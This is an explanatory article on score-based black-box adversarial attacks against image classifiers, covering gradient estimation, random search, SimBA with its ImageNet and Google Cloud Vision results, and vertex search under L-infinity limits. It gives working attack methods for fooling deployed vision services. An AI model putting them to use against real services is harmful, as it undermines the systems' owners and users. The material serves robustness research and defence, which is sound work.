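# Score-based adversarial attacks without gradient estimation: SimBA, vertex search and Square Attack

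## Attacking a classifier that returns only scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class, say 0.60 for "cat" and 0.30 for "fox". The class with the highest score becomes the label. Since about 2013, researchers have known that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can alter the label even though a person sees no difference. In a score-based attack, the attacker looks for such a change by submitting pictures and reading the scores, without seeing the classifier's weights. Some attacks use the scores to estimate which direction of change would most increase the classifier's error, then step that way. SimBA, Square Attack and the searches over corners described in later sections skip this estimate. They try a change and keep it if the scores move in the desired direction.

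### The problem an attacker has to solve

An image can be treated as a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a correctly classified image *x*, a second image is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label, its distance from *x* is at most epsilon, and all its values lie between 0 and 1, so that it is a valid image. The difference between the two images is the perturbation.

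Distance can be measured in several ways here. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so with epsilon at 0.05, every value in the picture may change by up to 0.05 at once. The images within that limit form a box called the L-infinity ball, whose corners are called vertices. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an L2 limit can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

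Numerical limits in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 26, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1 but far exceeds the L-infinity limit. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SimBA, acknowledges that all three norms are stand-ins for what a person would notice.

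An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Either way the attacker turns the task into minimising a number, the loss *L*, within the limit:

$$\min_{\hat{x} \in [0,1]^d} L(f(\hat{x}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here *f* returns the scores, *y* is the correct class and *p* names the norm. For untargeted attacks the usual choice of *L* is the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Once it is negative, the attack has succeeded. Suppose the classifier knows three classes and the picture shows a cat:

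| Image | Cat (correct) | Fox | Dog | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After change A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After change B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| After change C | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

Only change C fools the classifier. Some attacks, including SimBA, minimise the score of the correct class and ignore the other scores. A is better than B by that measure (0.50 against 0.52), but B is much better by the margin, because it leaves the score of "fox" just below that of the correct class.

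For a targeted attack, the loss becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. If the attacker wants "dog", the loss for the original image starts at 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) takes logarithms of the scores before subtracting, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class, which makes the raw differences hard to use.

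### What the attacker sees, and what it costs

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each value in the image. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a step in the direction given by the gradient, moves the result back into the permitted region if it falls outside, and repeats.

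A company that sells image recognition over the internet does not give out its model's weights. It may return a score for every class, scores for only the top few, or just a label. Attacks that use only the label are called decision-based attacks, and they need far more queries than attacks that use scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores visible, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. Methods have improved since then, but the gap remains. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) report that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks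 need thousands.

(An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that with PGD, and hope that the result carries over to the real target. It often does, but not reliably, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.)

A query is one evaluation of the target classifier on one image. Attackers try to use few queries because running a large network takes far more computation than their own arithmetic, and the network's owner may charge for each query or limit how many a customer can make. Ilyas and colleagues noted that in 2018 Clarifai charged at least 2.40 dollars per thousand predictions after a free allowance, so an attack with a million queries cost about 2,400 dollars. Guo and colleagues calculated that some earlier attacks on Google's Cloud Vision service could cost up to 150 dollars for a single image, so they add a query budget to the problem as a second constraint,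 alongside the limit on the perturbation.

### Estimating the gradient

The natural plan for someone who has scores but no gradient is to reconstruct the gradient from the scores. ZOO, the attack of Chen and colleagues, begins from the textbook formula. Raise one value of the image by a tiny amount *h* (they used 0.0001), query, lower it by the same amount, query again, and divide the difference in loss by 2*h*:

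$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that changes only value *i*. That gives the slope along one coordinate. The Inception v3 network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 coordinates and so 536,406 queries for one full gradient. Moving each value only upwards and comparing with the unchanged image brings this down to 268,204. At the price of 1.50 dollars per thousand that Google was charging in 2019, one gradient would cost about 400 dollars, and PGD usually wants many of them. ZOO avoids the full bill by updating a small batch of coordinates at a time, at two queries per coordinate.

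Later methods stopped working one coordinate at a time. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues, NES, is named after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method it adapts. It draws a random direction *u* that changes every pixel, queries the classifier on two copies of the image, one shifted slightly along *u* and the other slightly against it, and weights *u* by the difference in score. It then averages these weighted directions over a modest number of draws and uses the result as the gradient in PGD.

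A few dozen or a few hundred random directions cannot pin down 268,203 unknowns, so why does this work at all? Because the estimate can be poor. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how poor. They gave a one-step attack the true sign of the gradient on a random 20% of coordinates and coin flips on the rest, and it still fooled the network on more than 60% of images. (Coin flips are right half the time, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. That is still a long way from knowing the gradient.)

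The same paper proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for someone who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But attackers do know that gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They also know that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so one estimate can serve a whole tile of *k* by *k* pixels, which divides the number of unknowns by *k*². The paper's own attack, Bandits, uses both facts. It is named after the branch of optimisation in which a player learns only the loss of the move actually made. NES and Bandits became the methods that any attack without gradient estimation had to beat.

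### Random search

The alternative, random search, predates these attacks. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed random trials for tuning systems with many parameters and described a device that carried them out. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit a 1963 paper by Rastrigin with introducing random search. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, state the basic rule. The search picks a random point at a fixed distance from the current one and evaluates the function there. It moves to the new point if the value is lower and the point is allowed, and otherwise stays where it is. In either case, it then draws again.

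In an attack on a classifier, the current point is the perturbed image and the function is the loss. The proposal distribution is the rule for drawing the next change. It can pick one pixel, one wave pattern or one square patch instead of a point on a sphere of fixed radius, and the attacks in the following sections differ mostly in this choice.

Random search and gradient estimation both use the difference between the loss after a trial change *u* and the loss before it, as Dashtbani and colleagues show by comparing the two formulas. A gradient estimator multiplies *u* by this difference (suitably scaled), usually combines many such terms, and then moves the image. Random search uses only the sign of the difference. If the loss fell, the trial image becomes the current image. This move takes one query, because the attacker already knows the loss at the old point. If the loss rose, the basic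 method makes no use of the result. The number of queries random search needs therefore depends on how often a proposal succeeds and how much each success lowers the loss.

Classical theory moderately supports random search. According to Solis and Wets, Rastrigin showed that random search descends faster on a linear function than minimising one coordinate after another, though other researchers' experiments found the reverse close to a local minimum. Solis and Wets also warn that for any search confined to the neighbourhood of the current point, it is easy to construct a function on which the search gets stuck at a bad point. This matters less for an attack than for most minimisation problems, because the attacker can use any point in the permitted region with a negative margin, even if it isn't the lowest.

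Gradient-free attacks on image classifiers appeared early. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, from December 2016, is the second entry in the chronology in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku et al., 2019). Its first attack simply changed a randomly chosen pixel by a large amount and checked whether the label changed. This worked surprisingly often on small images, though it sometimes needed pixel values outside the valid range.

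Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's second attack is a greedy local search. It starts with a random 10% of the pixel positions, tries a change at each one separately, and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. It then alters the few most damaging pixels and takes its next candidates from small squares around them. On ImageNet it changed about 0.5% of the pixels. Its weakness is the number of queries, since testing 10% of the positions in a 224 by 224 image takes about 5,000 before it keeps any change. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan fairly describe each round as an implicit approximation to the gradient, so the line between attacks that estimate gradients and attacks that don't is not perfectly sharp. Pixel-by-pixel greedy search is still being developed, and *GreedyPixel* (2025) adds a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first.

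### Measuring an attack

The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds no adversarial example within its query limit. It excludes images the classifier already mislabels, because the attack would succeed on them without changing anything. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack fools it on 600 of those 800. The failure rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%, and the robust accuracy is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. A better attack might lower that 20%, so robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is only an upper bound on the model's actual robustness.

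The average query count can be misleading because most images take few queries to attack successfully, but a few take very many. If five attacks take 100, 150, 200, 250 and 9,300 queries, the average is 2,000 and the median is 200. Guo and colleagues prefer the median for this reason.

Papers also commonly average query counts over successful attacks only. This can make a better attack look worse, because the extra images it succeeds on are the hard ones, which take more queries. In the Bandits paper of Ilyas and colleagues, for example, one version of their attack averaged 1,781 queries under an L-infinity limit, against 1,735 for NES. But it failed about half as often, and it averaged only 1,214 queries on the images where NES also succeeded. An average therefore means little without the failure rate and the query limit.

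Gradient masking can also make robust accuracy misleading. Gradients are masked when they don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. PGD then fails and the model looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several ways defences cause this, such as adding randomness to the input or chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. A simpler way is to make the classifier's output so close to certain that the loss and its gradient both round to zero. Masking is still a problem, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks.

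Score-based attacks that estimate gradients can fail in the same way, since they use the scores to approximate the same uninformative gradient. Random search can compare images that are much further apart, and a surface that is jagged or flat over short distances may still drop over a longer step. But if the scores stay flat across the whole permitted region, random search has no information to guide it either.

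## SimBA: stepping along one orthonormal direction at a time

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) is random search with a very simple proposal distribution. Every trial change has the same length and is at right angles to all the others. Guo and colleagues implemented it in under 20 lines of code and offered it as a baseline for later attacks. They reasoned that natural images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's label changes, so an attacker doesn't need to choose the exact direction of approach carefully.

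### Two tries per direction

The attacker picks a set *Q* of directions and a step size, written epsilon. (In SimBA, epsilon is the length of a single step, not the limit on the whole perturbation.) A direction is a list of *d* numbers, one for each value in the image. The directions in *Q* are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The attack then runs as follows:

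1. Query the original image and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Draw at random a direction *q* that the attack has not used yet.
3. Add epsilon times *q* to the current image and query. If the probability of the correct class fell, keep the change and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise subtract epsilon times *q* from the current image and query. If the probability fell, keep that change.
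5. If neither sign helped, leave the image as it was. Either way, go back to step 2, and stop once another class has the highest score or the query budget runs out.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.60 for "cat". Adding the first direction raises this to 0.61, but subtracting it gives 0.58, so the attacker keeps the subtraction after two queries. Adding the second direction lowers the probability to 0.57, so the attacker keeps the addition after one query. Adding the third gives 0.573 and subtracting it gives 0.571, both above 0.57, so the attacker drops that direction. After five queries, the probability has fallen by 0.03.

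One of the two signs usually works because, over a short distance, the probability changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved. If adding a direction raises the probability, subtracting it should lower the probability by about as much. If the first try works half the time, each direction takes 1.5 queries on average, and Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5. For a targeted attack, the attacker keeps a change if the probability of the chosen wrong class rises.

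Like other forms of basic random search, SimBA ignores how much each step lowers the score. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, describe the method as greedily choosing signs, one after another, for steps of fixed length. If the directions were single pixel values and the score were exactly linear, a full pass through *Q* would move every value by epsilon against the sign of its gradient. A white-box attacker can make the same move in one step with the true gradient. SimBA usually fools the classifier long before it has found all the signs.

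### How large the perturbation can get

Because the directions are orthonormal, the attacker knows in advance how large the perturbation can become. Let $\alpha_t$ be the amount moved along the direction drawn at round *t*. It is epsilon, minus epsilon, or zero if both signs failed. After *T* rounds the perturbation is

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t$$

Its squared L2 length is the sum of all products $\alpha_t \alpha_s \, (q_t \cdot q_s)$. The products with *t* different from *s* vanish, since the two directions are at right angles, and $q_t \cdot q_t$ is 1. That leaves

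$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T\epsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta_T\|_2 \le \sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$$

Only accepted steps add to the norm of the perturbation, because the image doesn't change when both signs fail. With 400 accepted steps of 0.2, the norm is at most √400 × 0.2 = 4. Clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 can make it slightly smaller. If all 400 steps had pointed the same way, the norm could have reached 80.

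SimBA never draws a direction twice, because overlapping directions could partly cancel, wasting queries, or reinforce each other, making the perturbation grow faster.

The formula implies a trade-off between queries and visibility. A norm of 4 allows 100 steps of 0.4, 400 steps of 0.2 or 1,600 steps of 0.1. Guo and colleagues suggest a larger step when queries are scarce and a smaller one when the perturbation has to be small. They also plotted the probability of the correct class against the step size for randomly drawn directions, and found that the average fall was almost proportional to the step. If it were exactly proportional, doubling the step would halve the number of steps needed and increase the final norm by about 41%, so a poor choice of step size doesn't ruin the attack.

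### Single pixels or cosine waves

The simplest choice for *Q* is the pixel basis, in which each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. A step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 brightness levels out of 255, which is large. After 400 accepted steps on a 224 by 224 colour image, the attacker has altered 400 of 150,528 values, or about 0.3%. The changes appear as scattered, sharp dots, and Guo and colleagues liken this version to an L0 attack.

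Their other choice comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The transform rewrites one colour channel of *N* by *N* pixels as a sum of *N* by *N* wave patterns, each with a coefficient giving how strongly it is present. The pattern with index (*u*, *v*) has at row *i* and column *j* the value

$$q_{u,v}(i,j) = c_u c_v \cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2N} \cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2N}$$

where rows and columns count from 0, $c_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and every other *c* is $\sqrt{2/N}$. The indices count half-waves down and across the image. With *u* and *v* both 0, the pattern is uniform and adding it brightens the whole channel. Small indices give broad, smooth bands, and large ones give a fine texture. The factors in front make the patterns orthonormal, so the norm bound holds for them too.

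To build such a direction, the attacker sets one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0, then runs the transform backwards. *Projection Probability Driven Black Box Attack* (2020) builds directions this way but keeps only low frequencies, which reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to about 1,500. A step of 0.2 along one wave in a 224 by 224 channel changes nearly every pixel in the channel, typically by about 0.0009, or roughly a quarter of one brightness level.

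The preference for low frequencies goes back to *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018), which restricted several existing black-box attacks to low-frequency changes and reported that this cut the number of queries they needed by a factor of two to four. SimBA-DCT, the low-frequency version of SimBA, applies the same restriction. Guo and colleagues tested random directions on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Adding or subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of low-frequency directions, compared with 73% of single pixel values. The average drop was also larger for low-frequency directions, so the attacker wastes fewer queries and makes more progress with each accepted step.

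SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another thirty-second whenever it has tried them all. The settings that Andriushchenko and colleagues later used for ResNet-50 suggest that these fractions apply to each side of the image, so a 224 by 224 image starts with a 28 by 28 block of frequencies whose sides grow by 7 at a time. The starting block contains 784 frequencies per colour channel, or 2,352 across three channels.

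Any orthonormal set would work in principle, but random directions take a lot of memory. The Gram–Schmidt process, the usual way to make them orthogonal, has to store every direction drawn so far. For ImageNet, 10,000 stored directions would contain about 1.5 billion numbers. Pixels and cosine waves avoid this problem because the attacker can compute each one from its index.

### The ImageNet experiments

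Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly. They used a step size of 0.2 and allowed 10,000 directions for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, with the target class drawn at random. For comparison, they ran NES and Bandits with default settings and took the figures for AutoZOOM from its paper. AutoZOOM is a successor to ZOO that searches in an autoencoder's compressed representation. Its figures are for Inception v3, not ResNet-50.

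| Goal | Attack | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| | Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| | SimBA | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| | SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| A chosen wrong label | NES | 20,614 | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| | AutoZOOM | 13,525 | 26.74 | 100% |
| | SimBA | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| | SimBA-DCT | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

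(The paper's text gives 1,232 instead of 1,283 for SimBA-DCT. Either way, it used about a quarter of the queries that Bandits did.)

These results are striking for such a simple method, but the comparison somewhat favors SimBA because it has no norm limit. With 10,000 directions and a step of 0.2, its perturbation could in theory have reached a norm of 20 and still counted as a success, while the average of exactly 5.00 for Bandits suggests that Bandits had a fixed limit of 5. SimBA's average norm was lower, so most of its successes probably stayed within that limit, but the hardest images need the most steps and so the largest perturbations. When Andriushchenko and colleagues applied a limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images for the same type of network.

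The NES rows also look odd, because NES needed fewer queries and succeeded more often on the targeted task than on the easier untargeted one. The norms differ between the two tasks, so different default limits may be the reason. This makes the untargeted NES result a weak point of comparison.

SimBA-DCT needs fewer queries than the pixel version of SimBA on most images, but more on a few. In the untargeted test, the median was 582 queries for SimBA-DCT and 944 for SimBA, and one image took SimBA-DCT only 36. In the targeted test, SimBA-DCT again had the lower median, 4,854 against 7,038, but the higher average. It failed on some images even after 60,000 queries (about 2.5% according to the paper's text, 3.5% according to its table), while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Some images apparently need fine detail in the perturbation, which SimBA-DCT can't add until it reaches higher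 frequencies. Guo and colleagues thought that choosing the frequency range separately for each image might combine the advantages of both versions, and left this for later work.

The number of queries needed also depends on the network. DenseNet-121 was the easiest of the three tested to fool. Nearly all attacks on it succeeded within 6,000 queries for SimBA and 4,000 for SimBA-DCT. On Inception v3, some images took more than 10,000.

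On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, the advantage of the waves disappeared. Both versions succeeded on every image, and SimBA averaged 322 queries against 353 for SimBA-DCT. The perturbations were also slightly smaller for SimBA, with an average norm of 2.04 against 2.21. An image of this size has only 3,072 values, so leaving out the high frequencies saves much less. (AutoZOOM averaged 259 queries on CIFAR-10, though with a larger norm of 3.53.)

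### The test on Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues also attacked the 2019 version of Google's commercial image-labelling service. The service returned scores only for the concepts it recognised, so they changed the attack's goal to removing the original top three concepts. The loss was the highest score that any of these three still received.

On 50 random images, SimBA succeeded about 70% of the time within 5,000 calls, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. The comparison attack, a low-frequency version of a decision-based attack, succeeded 25% of the time, though it had less information. In the published example, SimBA raised the service's scores for a picture of camera equipment from 61% to 94% for "gun" and from 53% to 94% for "weapon".

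The result showed that an attack on a real service could succeed at a modest price using only a partial list of scores. It is now seven years old and covers 50 images, so it doesn't show how the same service would respond today.

### Steps that SimBA cannot take back

SimBA's main weakness is that it can't undo an earlier step. It uses each direction only once, and the directions are at right angles to each other, which keeps the perturbation small but also means that no combination of the remaining directions can cancel a step already taken. Suppose that early in an attack, brightening one pixel lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.600 to 0.599. Several hundred steps later the picture has changed, and darkening that pixel would now help much more. SimBA can't darken it, because none of the remaining directions changes that pixel. The same problem occurs when the directions are waves.

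A step that achieves little hardly matters when there is no norm limit, because the attacker can make up for it with more good ones. Under a limit, every accepted step uses the same share of the allowance, however little it achieves. With steps of 0.2 and an L2 limit of 5, SimBA reaches the limit after 625 accepted steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted success rate against queries and found that SimBA's success rate levelled off for this reason, while those of Bandits and their own Square Attack kept rising. They add that SimBA's steps are each small in L2 norm, so the attack uses little of its allowance early on, when a larger change might have fooled the classifier at once.

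Lord and colleagues object to this way of testing. They argue that because SimBA was not built for a norm limit, an evaluator who wants one should build it into the attack rather than declare failures afterwards. The standard way is projection, as in PGD. If a trial image falls outside the permitted ball, the attacker moves it back to the surface before querying, and keeps it only if its score is better.

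Projection enforces the limit and also shrinks earlier steps. At a norm of 5, a new step of 0.2 at right angles raises the norm to 5.004, and scaling it back to 5 shrinks every earlier step by about 0.08%. After another 1,000 accepted steps, the earlier ones are less than half their original size. SimBA's design still prevents the attacker from reversing a particular mistake, but the shrinking makes room for new steps. The complete standstill therefore comes from the missing projection.

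A larger step might also help. Lord and colleagues tested a variant of SimBA that takes its directions from a similar model's gradients. Raising its step from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the median number of queries on VGG-16 from 117 to 15 without lowering the success rate. This result doesn't carry over directly to the pixel version, where no value can move by more than 1. A long step is also much more likely to help along these gradient-based directions than along a random wave.

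### Whether a learned basis beats the waves

Guo and colleagues suspected that a better choice of directions could make SimBA much more efficient. Lord and colleagues tested this with a variant called SimBA-PCA. They used the gradients of randomly chosen class scores to collect adversarial directions for a sample of images, then made these directions the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition gave an orthonormal set of directions, ordered by how much each contributes to reproducing the columns. If adversarial perturbations for different images have anything in common, the first directions should capture it.

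They ran SimBA with these learned directions, with pixels, with cosine waves, and with the principal components of the images, which are the main ways photographs differ from one another. All the versions used projection and the same norm limit. The learned directions clearly beat the image components, which in turn beat the pixels. But the learned directions did not beat the cosine waves, which performed very similarly and were sometimes slightly ahead.

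Lord and colleagues conclude that low-frequency waves, with a well-chosen cut-off, may be about as good as any fixed set of directions for SimBA. One experiment can't establish that for every possible set, but this was a demanding test because the learned directions came from actual gradients, while the waves need no data. Directions that change with the image can do better. Lord and colleagues needed far fewer queries with gradients from a similar model, and *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) also reports that a sufficiently similar model may yield better directions than the DCT.

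### SimBA in studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use SimBA, mostly as a baseline or to test defences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, included it in tests of stop-sign detection with the object detector YOLOv8. After they used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove noise from the attacked images, the detector scored 99.5% on a standard accuracy measure. Several retrained detectors scored above 99% on SimBA images without this repair, although one fell to 92%. The attacks had produced the test images beforehand. SimBA's strength is that it adapts to the outputs of the model it queries, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the retrained detectors would resist a fresh attack.

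SimBA's small steps also make it easy to detect. Each query differs from the previous one by only a step or two, and a service that records recent queries can detect the similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests such a detector on five attacks, including SimBA, with 20 query sequences for each. On average, it recognised an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Even the faster version of SimBA needed a median of hundreds of queries on ImageNet, so a service that blocked flagged users would stop most such attacks well before they succeeded.

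A weakness in SimBA's objective has also attracted attention. Because its loss covers only the correct class, the probability taken from that class can spread over ImageNet's 999 others. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift. Their remedy is to let the attack run untargeted for a few steps, see which wrong class is in the lead, and from then on raise the probability of that class. They tried it with SimBA-DCT on 100 images for each of five networks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 10,000 iterations:

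| Network | SimBA alone | With an early switch to a target |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% |

The gain is large on ResNet-50 but only one to six images out of 100 on the other networks. With each failure counted as 10,000 iterations, the average over all five networks fell only from 5,426 iterations to 5,164. The choice of target matters a lot, since aiming at a random wrong class cut SimBA's success on ResNet-50 to 14%. Waiting a few steps before choosing the target made almost no difference, because in every run the leading wrong class was still the one ranked second on the original image. On two networks trained to resist attacks, SimBA succeeded on only 22 to 28% of images, and the switch made no significant difference.

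A simpler remedy is to have SimBA minimise the margin loss, which automatically tracks the strongest wrong class. This is possible because SimBA already receives the scores of all the classes. Lord and colleagues use the margin loss in their own SimBA-style search. Tariolle and Yger's experiments with Square Attack also support using it, since the early switch helped when the loss ignored the other classes but had no effect with the margin loss.

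Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, used SimBA as a baseline under L-infinity limits with at most 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, SimBA fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.81% of images with an average of 233 queries. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.05, its success rate was 84.8% on Inception v3 with an average of 1,567 queries, and 80.4% on the transformer ViT-B/16 with 1,154. On the same Inception v3 model, Square Attack reached 99.6% with 221 queries.

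SimBA's search along one direction at a time is poorly suited to an L-infinity limit, at least in the pixel basis. The limit allows an attacker to change every value in the image, but at about 1.45 queries per direction, SimBA can test only about 6,900 of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 image with 10,000 queries, or 2.6%.

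## The parsimonious attack: choosing a vertex of the L-infinity ball

Under an L-infinity limit, SimBA's pixel version leaves nearly all of the image untouched. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, go to the other extreme. Their attack moves every value by the full epsilon from the start, so the attacker only has to decide which values go up and which go down. (Epsilon is again the largest allowed change here, not a step size as in SimBA.)

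### Why look only at the corners

Moon and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51 and a probability of 0.10 gives 2.30, so in this section the attacker wants a high loss, not a low one. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is roughly

$$\ell(x+\delta, y) \approx \ell(x, y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x, y)$$

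The first term doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the attacker maximises the second, with every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. Over a bounded region, a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner.

The second term is the sum, over all values in the image, of the change $\delta_i$ times the slope $g_i$ of the loss. Because the L-infinity ball is a box, each change can be chosen separately. Each product is largest when the change is plus epsilon for a positive slope and minus epsilon for a negative one, however small the slope. With an epsilon of 0.05 and slopes of 3 and −0.1, the best perturbation is (0.05, −0.05), which raises the loss by 0.155. Moving the second value only half as far would reduce that gain by 0.0025 without reducing the perturbation's L-infinity norm.

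The white-box attacks also solve this linear program. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step forerunner of PGD, solves it once, using the gradient at the original image, while PGD solves a series of them, with a new gradient each time.

Moon and colleagues also ran PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network and found most of the perturbation's values at plus or minus epsilon, with a similar result on ImageNet. This is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because PGD under an L-infinity limit moves every value by the same step and uses only the sign of the loss's slope. A value whose slope keeps the same sign for a few steps reaches the limit even if it hardly affects the loss. *GreedyPixel* later reported that 70.43% of values were at plus or minus epsilon in 1,000 examples from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that some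 exceptions are unavoidable, since a pixel value of 0.98 can't rise by 0.05 without leaving the valid range.

The linear approximation treats the slopes as constant across the box, but in a real network they change as the image changes, so the highest loss may lie inside the box instead of at a corner. This is a minor problem for an attacker, who needs only a misclassified image, not the highest possible loss. Restricting the search to corners hurts only if the box contains adversarial images but none of them is at a corner.

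More importantly, the best sign for one pixel now depends on the signs of the others. If the slopes were constant, the attacker could find every sign without a search, by testing each value once.

### From signs to sets

The box around an Inception v3 image has $2^{268203}$ corners, a number with more than 80,000 digits. To search them, Moon and colleagues turn the choice of signs into the choice of a set. Let *V* contain every position in the image, with the three colour channels counted separately, and let *S* contain the positions that the attacker raises by epsilon. All the others go down by epsilon. The quantity to maximise is

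$$F(S) = f\Big(x + \epsilon \sum_{i \in S} e_i - \epsilon \sum_{i \notin S} e_i\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that changes only value *i*. For an untargeted attack, *f* is the loss for the correct class. For a targeted attack, it is minus the loss for the chosen wrong class. The empty set stands for the image with every value lowered by epsilon, and adding a position to *S* moves its value up by twice epsilon.

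The marginal gain of an element *e* is the amount by which adding it raises the objective:

$$\Delta(e \mid S) = F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S)$$

An attacker who already knows *F*(*S*) can measure a marginal gain with one query.

Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Some set functions are much easier to handle because their gains shrink as the set grows. The tenth smoke detector in a house adds less safety than the second did. A function is submodular if this holds everywhere, that is, if for any set *A* contained in a larger set *B*, and any *e* outside *B*,

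$$\Delta(e \mid A) \ge \Delta(e \mid B)$$

Simple greedy methods have guarantees on submodular functions. If adding an element never lowers the value, picking the element with the largest gain each time, up to a fixed number of elements, reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. The attacker's *F* doesn't meet that condition, since raising a pixel can lower the loss. For submodular functions without this condition, Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák proved in 2011 that a method that both adds and removes elements reaches at least one third of the best value.

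A linear loss would always satisfy the submodularity inequality with equality, because the gain from raising position *i* would be $2\epsilon g_i$ whatever else the set contained. The question is how far a real network's loss departs from this linear case.

### Two pixels that reinforce each other

Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that *F* need not be submodular. Both pixels start at 0 and epsilon is 1. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$, so raising either pixel lowers that probability.

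| Pixels raised | Image | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| First only | (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Second only | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.12 | 2.127 |

Raising the second pixel increases the loss by 0.57 when the first pixel is down and by 1.43 when the first is up. This violates submodularity, which requires the gain to shrink or stay the same once the first pixel is raised.

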